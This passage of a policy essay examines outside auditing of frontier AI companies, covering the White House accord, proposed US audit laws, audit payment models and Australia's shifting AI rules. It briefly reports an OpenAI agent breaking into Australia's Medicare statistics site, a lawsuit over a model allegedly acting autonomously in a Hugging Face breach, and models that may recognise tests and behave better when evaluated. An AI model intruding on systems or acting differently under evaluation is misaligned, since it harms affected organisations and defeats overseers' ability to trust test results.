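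The accord also went further than SB 53 in one respect, because it included the outside audit that California's legislators had removed. But the administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, although the accord depends on outside auditors. He mentioned the Justice Department, FBI and CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public.

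Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people thought should replace it. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considered it in many ways a positive step toward an industry standard, although it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted strong legal liability and regulation instead, arguing that competition drives the companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown that they adjust their safety policies with competitors in mind, which supports his point about competition. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to carry them out either way.

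No company has to sign the accord to get paid or to sell a model, so for now it does not bind in practice. It could still gain legal weight through California's SB 53, which requires companies to address "industry-consensus best practices" in their frameworks. The accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and what they settle on could count. A company that wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework would then risk a penalty if it skipped the audit, though neither the accord nor SB 53 requires the company to include it.

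The accord could also carry weight in lawsuits. Two legal organisations have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, under a California computer fraud law. They also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. If such a case reached trial, lawyers could point to the accord as evidence of what six leading companies thought they should be doing, as Darling's lawyers did with the hospital accreditation standards.

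### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, 2026, after the companies met with its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Part of the accord | By December 31, 2026 | By January 31, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
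| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
| Board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

The same six companies agreed to these dates, with SpaceX now named in place of its subsidiary xAI. The dates remain voluntary, and the board meeting is only an aim. But the dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company which auditor it has hired. The companies still largely decide who counts as an independent auditor.

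The auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check the companies against. They could help by pointing out gaps while the companies are still writing the standards, but an auditor that helps design controls may be reluctant to criticise them afterwards. In February, even a completely independent auditor could judge only the design of the new controls, as in a Type 1 SOC 2 report, and could say little about whether they work.

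The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every date by signing a contract in December, adopting its own minimum standards in January and leaving the audit open-ended. The auditor's report would go to the board committee, and the December commitments do not include publishing it.

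## Outside audits of frontier AI: who may audit and who checks the auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a new consultancy could take the job. It also does not define independence or specify what the auditor has to examine, and the deadlines that Stan reported do not fill these gaps. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) points out that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

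Firms that want to do these audits have asked for rules. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls, warned in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, transparent methods and independent reviews of their work. An auditor made a similar request in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut.

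These auditors sell the service they want regulated, and rules that keep out cheap competitors would benefit them. But Wheeler, who writes for the Brookings Institution, identified much the same gap, and Desai's main example is convincing regardless of who offers it. In that example, a firm helps a developer design its safety controls, then tests them under a narrow contract and reports that they work. Customers who do not know what the contract left out may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

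### What outsiders already test

In a model evaluation, testers give an AI model tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length and complexity of the tasks a model can complete without human help. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people overseeing it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test for dangers such as models helping with cyberattacks.

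These testers have no agreed pass mark. They may compare a model with its predecessors, with human experts or with the thresholds in the developer's own safety framework. Their access also varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers that allow more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments.

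A good result in a model evaluation is limited evidence that the model is safe, partly because testers can run only so many trials. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, testers who run 300 trials have about a 97 percent chance of never seeing it, yet it would happen about 100 times in a million tasks. Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a more skilful user would find, or the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Even a perfect evaluation would not show whether the company protects the model's weights from theft or follows its own safety framework.

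### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates examine how a company manages AI, not its models. The standard, published in December 2023, requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have certificates, according to CEPA, which calls the standard AI's first global trust mark.

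The certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. A company can have a well-documented procedure for accepting risks that most people would consider too high. Some large companies, including Google and Microsoft, have certified only parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to check which parts a certificate covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a fairly complete system for checking its auditors. ISO and its sister body, the IEC, write the standard, but private certifiers do the audits. National accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for them. In January 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution.

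Accreditation bodies usually review a certifier's files and watch some of its audits. In American laboratories, federal reviewers who accompanied state inspectors found far fewer missed problems than reviewers who inspected separately afterward. Nobody routinely repeats ISO/IEC 42001 audits independently, so there is no figure for how much certifiers miss.

AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The AICPA and the company offer it together with a SOC 2 examination, so accountants check security controls and testers try out the agent. Desai, whose firm works in the same market, welcomes the quarterly retesting, which suits software that changes every few weeks much better than an annual visit does.

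A pass is evidence about an agent that a business might buy, but it is little help in judging a developer's unreleased models, which may be its most dangerous ones. The weaknesses of SOC 2 also remain, because the company still chooses its accountant and the scope of the examination.

AIUC-1 involves both technical evaluators and accountants. The evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, but few have audited an organisation. Accountants know how to test controls and evidence, but may not recognise a dangerous capability. Desai argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. A company that hires only one kind of auditor could therefore meet the December deadline with an incomplete audit.

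### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify frontier AI companies' safety and security claims, and to judge the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models used only internally.

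Audits vary in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- Level 1 is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's word and can assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
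- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Level 4 is extremely demanding. Staff at Maryland General altered their machine's readings, and two teams of inspectors visited without noticing. An AI company's records are far more complicated than a hospital laboratory's, and an auditor would have to know that the model it tested was the one the company actually used. Still, ranking audits by how well they would detect lying is useful, because most inspectors in other industries largely assume the records are honest.

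The levels describe the audit, not the company. A developer with a poor safety record could undergo a level 2 audit and receive a damning report. If customers treat the level as a grade for the company, they will make the same mistake as those who treat a SOC 2 report as a certificate.

The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly, and auditors would periodically examine slower-moving matters such as governance. Letting conclusions lapse in this way is probably the proposal's most useful departure from hospital accreditation, where a favourable decision normally lasts three years.

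### An auditor of auditors

The paper recommends two ways of checking the auditors. The first is an accreditation programme, run by the organisations that evaluate AI, with tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, so an auditor could be qualified to judge a company's cybersecurity but not its tests for biological risks. This would address the mismatch of skills that Desai describes, but the evaluators would be setting the entry requirements for their own profession.

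The second is a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges and can penalise them. The new body would write standards for AI auditors, subject to final approval by the government, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Peer review of SOC 2 work provides weaker oversight because accountants inspect one another.

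Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of how good the audits are and publish the results. Insurers have the best motive, since they lose money if they trust a bad audit. If AI companies pay for a study, it would need the same protection from its sponsors as the audits do.

The paper's rules on independence go further than Desai's. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would face a waiting period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also asks governments to require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence. Medicare and the Pentagon show how much pressure a government can exert as a customer, although the Pentagon retreated in 2026 when small suppliers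 objected.

### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher and one of the 48 authors, had earlier proposed a more decentralised arrangement. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government authorises and oversees several private bodies, and a developer can choose to join one. The body certifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for negligence or similar wrongs.

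Ball prefers private bodies because he expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. Several bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and developers would move towards those that worked. Oversight would apply to the whole company rather than to individual models, since companies now update their models almost weekly. The arrangement is voluntary, so it would have to be more attractive to developers than existing law.

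That last feature is also the main difficulty. A developer benefits from the legal shield only if it expects to lose lawsuits over its customers' misconduct. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do, few will accept closer oversight in exchange for the shield. If courts often do, the shield is valuable to developers, but the people it prevents from suing must bear their own losses.

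Competition between the private bodies could also reward leniency, as it can among hospital accreditors. Ball acknowledges this risk and includes safeguards against it. But leniency would matter more here, because a lenient body would be granting legal protection as well as a certificate. In *Darling*, the accreditation standards helped a patient prove negligence, whereas a certificate under Ball's plan would help keep such a case out of court.

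A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The article reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies about the plan.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal AI law. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an "independent verification organization" twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license these organisations.

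To get a licence, an applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its procedure for correcting problems and how it would keep up with the technology. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. This is an odd requirement for an organisation that AI developers would pay, and its effect would depend largely on how the Center interpreted it. Developers would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They could impose security rules, but the auditor would have to report any significant limit on its access.

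Under the draft, the Center could also order an extra audit, similar to the validation survey, to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the developer would arrange this audit, and the draft did not require a different auditor, even though the original one would probably repeat its own mistakes.

The draft would have given auditors broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had approved. An injured person could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The argument for immunity is that a small audit firm could not survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, so few would enter the market without protection. But the risk of being sued gives auditors a reason to be careful, and the draft would have removed most of that risk. Brundage and colleagues favour protecting only auditors who follow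 established best practice.

The verification rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audit was due within a year, so there would have been time for only about five rounds before then.

The two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a revised version on July 23, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two kinds of audit.

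The first checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Any competent outsider can do it if neither side has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. By comparison, the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Each day of a continuing violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that went a year without hiring an auditor could owe $365 million.

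The second kind of audit is for the largest companies and assesses whether the framework is good enough. Only a licensed verification organisation can do it. The organisation must report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the company at the same time, which leaves the company less room to negotiate over the wording. This audit also covers models that the company uses only internally.

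| Proposal | Who approves the evaluators | Which developers | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by licence | Annual revenue above $500 million | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody, but the Act requires competence and independence | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Once a year |
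| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Commerce Department, by licence | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | At least every six months |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody, but evaluators register | Frontier AI companies | Periodically |

Separating the two audits solves a problem with the accord, which could let a company with modest controls do better than one with ambitious controls. The spending threshold also covers a start-up that spends billions on training before it earns much, which California's revenue threshold would not.

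Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed assessment requirement would take effect a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first organisation able to do the work. The Pentagon and the EU instead set dates, then had to postpone them because the assessors or the standards were not ready. The Act avoids that problem, but a single licensed organisation would start the one-year period for every company above the threshold, and if no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

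### What a licensed verifier would have to decide

The verifier mainly assesses whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the Act's definition, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The principle is clear, but applying it depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. For example, if a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a $10 trillion disaster, the benefits would exceed the expected loss only if the probability of disaster were below 0.2%.

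- If the probability of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model passes.
- If it is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the model fails.

Two honest verifiers could easily differ by that much, and the company chooses which one to hire. The calculation also adds up gains and losses that go to different people, so it is not purely technical, and neither are some of the choices facing the EU's standards committee. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which it could use to narrow the choices in the calculation.

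The FRONTIER Act improves on the June draft's rules for disciplining verifiers. Both texts require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The June draft made no exception for a verifier that had warned the company and been ignored, which would have given verifiers a reason to avoid the riskiest developers. The Act protects a verifier that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

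Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, praised the Act for licensing competing organisations and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. That test works well where failures are common. In accredited hospitals, for example, serious deficiencies were common enough for Medicare's repeat inspections to expose an accreditor that missed them. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could go unnoticed for years. If it had four clients, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious failure every year, there would be about a two in three chance that none of them had one in five years. To detect a lax verifier sooner, the government would have to test some of the verified models itself.

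The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lists it as pending.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The bill would require independent evaluators to assess frontier companies and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the AI companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

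The evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. SOC 2 accountants describe their own market in similar terms, and the problem would be worse for AI because SOC 2 reports at least require a licensed accountant.

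An evaluator's warning would also not be enough to block a model. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to either the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

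There is a reasonable case for keeping these decisions away from officials. In June the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and an official who can revoke an auditor's licence can also put pressure on the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to an under secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. Hashim, a harsh critic of the draft, accepts that it reads like the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. He also prefers the draft's provisions on security and on AI systems that escape their developer's control to the FRONTIER Act's.

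But a court can restrain officials without letting evaluators certify themselves. Congress could require evaluators to be licensed, set the grounds for revoking a licence and allow appeals. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act would, so states could not make up for weak evaluators with their own rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill put its published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other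 objections.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there needed an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers left about half the plants under the old system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one that differed in four ways.

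1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
3. Independent engineers went back to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were inventing them. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

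The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most. Hospital accreditation lacks this kind of evidence, which comes from choosing plants at random and measuring what the inspections were supposed to improve.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits mattered most. Gujarat's auditors may also have been more willing to invent results than the professionals who would audit OpenAI or Google. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of a model. But a second team could repeat many of the tests on the same model, and auditors who expected this would have a reason to be careful.

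None of the federal proposals copies the Gujarat system. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both forbid fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but the company would still decide whom to hire the next year. The pressure to keep clients would be especially strong in frontier AI because there are so few of them. An auditor paid equally by all six of the accord's signatories would lose a sixth of that income by offending one of them.

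Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Both versions of the Obernolte–Trahan bill let the government charge large developers fees to cover some administrative costs, and Congress could extend those fees to pay for the audits. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder because it requires several qualified auditors for each company, and companies would worry about sharing secrets with a firm that might audit a competitor the next year. A regulator could start by choosing each company's auditor from a short approved list and replacing that auditor every few years.

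## The cases compared

| Case | Who wrote the standard | What refusing cost | Years from first voluntary version to binding force | Share complying when it bound | Who paid the inspector | Who checked the inspector | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Industry committees | Small fines | Varied by standard | Unknown | Government | Review commission and courts | Advice became a duty that courts would not enforce |
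| Hospitals | Surgeons, then the Joint Commission | Medicare payments | 46 (1919–1965) | 60% of hospitals | Hospital | State agencies, on a sample | Surveyors missed problems at 123 of 157 deficient hospitals |
| Clinical laboratories | College of American Pathologists | The right to test patients' samples | 26 (1962–1988) | Unknown | Laboratory | State agencies, on a sample | Two inspections missed falsified readings |
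| Health-record software | CCHIT, then HHS | Customers' federal subsidies | About 3 (2006–2009) | Under 15% of physicians had a system | Vendor | Accreditation body and ONC | A vendor allegedly typed in the test answers |
| Card payments | Card networks | The ability to take cards | Almost none | Unknown | Merchant | PCI Council | Heartland passed, then lost data on over 100 million cards |
| Cloud software (SOC 2) | AICPA | Sales to large customers | No clear date | Unknown | Software company | Other accountants | Alleged copied reports |
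| Defence contractors | NIST | Pentagon contracts | About 2 | 0 of 10 in a 2022 review | Contractor | Cyber AB | Contractors wrongly vouched for themselves |
| Hospital AI | Joint Commission and CHAI | Nothing yet | Not binding | One certified health system | Applicant | Nobody | None known |
| EU AI Act | European standards committee | An easier way to prove compliance | The law came first | Unknown | Company, if it needs an outside check | National authorities | Late standards |
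| Frontier AI | The companies | Fines in California for breaking their own frameworks | 2 (2023–2025) | Most leading developers | Company | Nobody | Companies loosened their promises |

The years are counted from a standard's first voluntary edition to the law or contract that penalized refusing it. Hospitals and laboratories face that penalty only if they refuse both private accreditation and state inspection. Half of the cases have no good figure for early compliance.

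### Buyers more often than scandals

In five of the seven older cases, whoever made the standard binding had money or customers to offer and needed a way to decide who qualified. Medicare had to choose hospitals, the health-record programme had to decide which software to subsidise, purchasing departments had to vet suppliers, and the Pentagon had to protect secrets. The card networks also had to decide who qualified, but they wrote their own standard. Congress wanted workplace safety standards quickly in 1970, but it had no payments to withhold.

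Only the 1988 laboratory rules clearly followed a scandal, and even then Congress was also responding to the spread of testing to doctors' offices.

Financial auditing has a similar history. Brundage and colleagues trace its modern form to the nineteenth century, when large sums began to cross borders, notably to pay for American railways. Investors' demand for audits had already created a large profession by the time Enron collapsed and Congress responded with tighter rules and closer government supervision of auditors.

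Pressure from buyers rarely gets every company to take part, though. Retailers and insurers push manufacturers to have their products tested, and the mark of one testing organisation, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless conclude that full participation has often required a government mandate. Buyer demand hasn't brought every company into SOC 2 either.

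### How early adoption fixed the level

When most of an industry already follows a standard, a legislature can make it binding with little opposition, but it is likely to require only what the industry already does. Congress did this with hospitals and workplace safety, and California's SB 53 let each company decide what its own framework would require.

Medicare's rule on utilisation review shows that a government can ask for more than common practice, since few hospitals had review committees beforehand. Adoption of health-record software was also low at first. In both cases the government offered new money to those who complied. The Pentagon, by contrast, asked existing suppliers to pay for proof that they were doing what they had already promised, and it backed down when they complained.

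Early adoption may also affect who controls the text. The Joint Commission kept control of its hospital standards, and for seven years they also limited what the government could put in its own. HHS took over the criteria for health-record software within about a year of attaching consequences to them, when few doctors used the software. Two cases are weak evidence, but frontier AI companies resemble the hospitals more than the software vendors, because they wrote and adopted their frameworks before any legislature took an interest.

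### Supervision on paper and in practice

Supervision of the inspectors sometimes came before failures. The 1988 laboratory law required the government to approve accreditors and evaluate them every year. Seven years before the eClinicalWorks settlement, HHS planned for an accreditation body to approve software certifiers. The Pentagon examined its assessment firms' computers before letting them inspect anyone. Hospitals are the main exception, because in 1965 Congress gave the Joint Commission a status that Medicare could not revoke until 2008.

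Failures usually prompted changes that strengthened supervision. After the failures at Maryland General, laboratory workers got a notice with a number for complaints. Two months after the accusations against Delve, the AICPA told peer reviewers to compare several SOC 2 files. Medicare restricted accreditors' consulting work nearly nine years after a newspaper investigation.

The same thing happened in aviation, with a much higher death toll. The Federal Aviation Administration let manufacturers' own employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems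 in 2020, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Creating a supervisor does not guarantee thorough checks either. The PCAOB has inspected American auditors for two decades and still complains that they tick boxes and risk missing larger problems. Supervisors who mostly read files are likely to find poor paperwork, whereas repeating an inspection shows whether the inspector was right. Among the older cases, only hospitals and laboratories had inspections routinely repeated, though the Gujarat experiment also used repeat measurements.

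### The standards that nobody made binding

All seven older cases are well documented because their standards became important. Most standards stay voluntary, and few people write histories of the ones that organisations ignored. The table therefore shows how standards become binding, but not how often. A pledge signed by a frontier AI company will not necessarily become binding as hospital standards did.

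If buyers are decisive, standards that no buyer requires should stay voluntary. Hospital accreditation was prestigious but stayed voluntary for 46 years, until Medicare needed a way to decide which hospitals qualified. Standards can also become voluntary again, as ONC's AI labels for health-record software did when the agency stopped requiring them.

It is hard to find a clear older example of an industry following a standard for decades without any penalty for refusing. Nuclear power comes close. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety across the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which draws on the work of Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, two scholars of private regulation, calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But INPO has close links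 to the industry's mutual insurer, and federal regulators back it, so its members are under outside pressure to comply.

### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which contained ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI. They included keeping AI under human control, telling people when AI is involved in a decision about them and letting them challenge the result. The government also proposed making nearly all of the standard compulsory for high-risk uses, through ten mandatory guardrails.

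The Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard* described the first nine of each set as "aligned closely", and *Australia*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, called them "identical in form". The tenth differed between the sets. In the voluntary set, it told organisations to consult the people their AI affects. Only the mandatory set required a conformity assessment, a check that the organisation had complied with the other nine.

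The introduction to the standard also explained that it set expectations for future legislation, and that its advice on records and testing would prepare organisations for conformity assessments. The text drew on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework, so international companies would have found much of it familiar. According to TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, Ed Husic, the minister responsible, said the government would legislate "as soon as we can".

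The Australian Government dropped the mandate on December 2, 2025. Under its *National AI Plan* (2025), existing laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and a new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported that the plan focused on attracting investment in data centres. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called it a major reversal, though they thought avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal.

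The government had a fair argument, since Australian consumer and privacy law already applied to AI. But the episode also fits the pattern in the older cases. A finished text and a ministerial promise were not enough when no funder was waiting for a test of which companies managed AI well. The government had also found that companies' practices were inconsistent, so it could not simply confirm what most of them did.

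The retreat lasted seven and a half months, until July 15, 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards backed by legislation. The government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the plans dealt mainly with data centres, copyright and the responsible use of AI.

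By then an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* dates the breach to June 18 and OpenAI's email to the government to September 10. The government did not know about the breach in July, so the breach cannot explain the change of course.

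It probably does explain what came next. The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. The same day, Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose heavy penalties. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, reports, AI companies would have to:

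- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change.

Albanese called Australia "a first mover", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), though California and the EU had already imposed several similar duties. Parliament has not yet passed Australia's proposed duties, which draw less on the country's own guardrails than on the safety frameworks that frontier companies began publishing in 2023. If the duties become law, the government will have made binding a practice that the companies started, and the nine matching guardrails will have contributed little.

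Australia is therefore evidence against the idea that a widely publicised voluntary standard tends to become law by itself. It is weaker evidence that governments can rely on voluntary standards for frontier AI for long.

### What may not carry over to frontier AI

Researchers who compare AI with older dangerous industries tend to be hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the work that borrows from domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. It responds that critics of the comparison mostly have weapons in mind, while it discusses civilian power stations. But frontier AI differs from all the older cases in at least five ways.

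Medicare judged accreditors by reinspecting a 5 percent sample of thousands of hospitals. Only six frontier AI companies signed the White House accord, and 5 percent of six is less than one. With so few audits, it would be hard to tell whether an auditor's record reflected care or luck. But a government could afford to repeat every audit, which Medicare never could.

A small industry may also regulate itself better. In nuclear power, which Gunningham and Rees studied, a serious accident at one plant would damage every operator's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier AI companies share a reputation in a similar way. The comparison is persuasive about accidents but less so about competition. An electricity company had little to gain from being first to run a more powerful reactor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competitors when loosening their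 safety policies.

AI models also change faster than an inspector can evaluate them. Outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and sometimes get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues, while certification in aviation takes months. Some companies have updated a model during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless. An auditor could assess the whole company instead, as hospital accreditors do, but well-run committees at a hospital don't guarantee that its patients get better.

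Evaluators do not agree on how to test whether a frontier model is safe, or even on what counts as a dangerous capability. Hospital accreditation ran for decades without a good measure of the quality of care, so the lack of an agreed test would not stop a standard from becoming binding, though it might make the standard a poor one.

Pathologists compared their results for more than a decade before they began accrediting laboratories, which suggests a better order for AI evaluation. Several teams could evaluate the same model and publish the differences in their results before anyone fixes a pass mark. Evaluators have started to set common working conditions. In 2025, a forum of outside evaluators issued a first standard for how to conduct independent evaluations.

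Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to outside evaluation than frontier developers sometimes suggest. Businesses routinely open confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. Frontier developers allow less access, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, see training data or a model's internal workings. More access would still not solve the problem of lying, since financial auditors see nearly everything and have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

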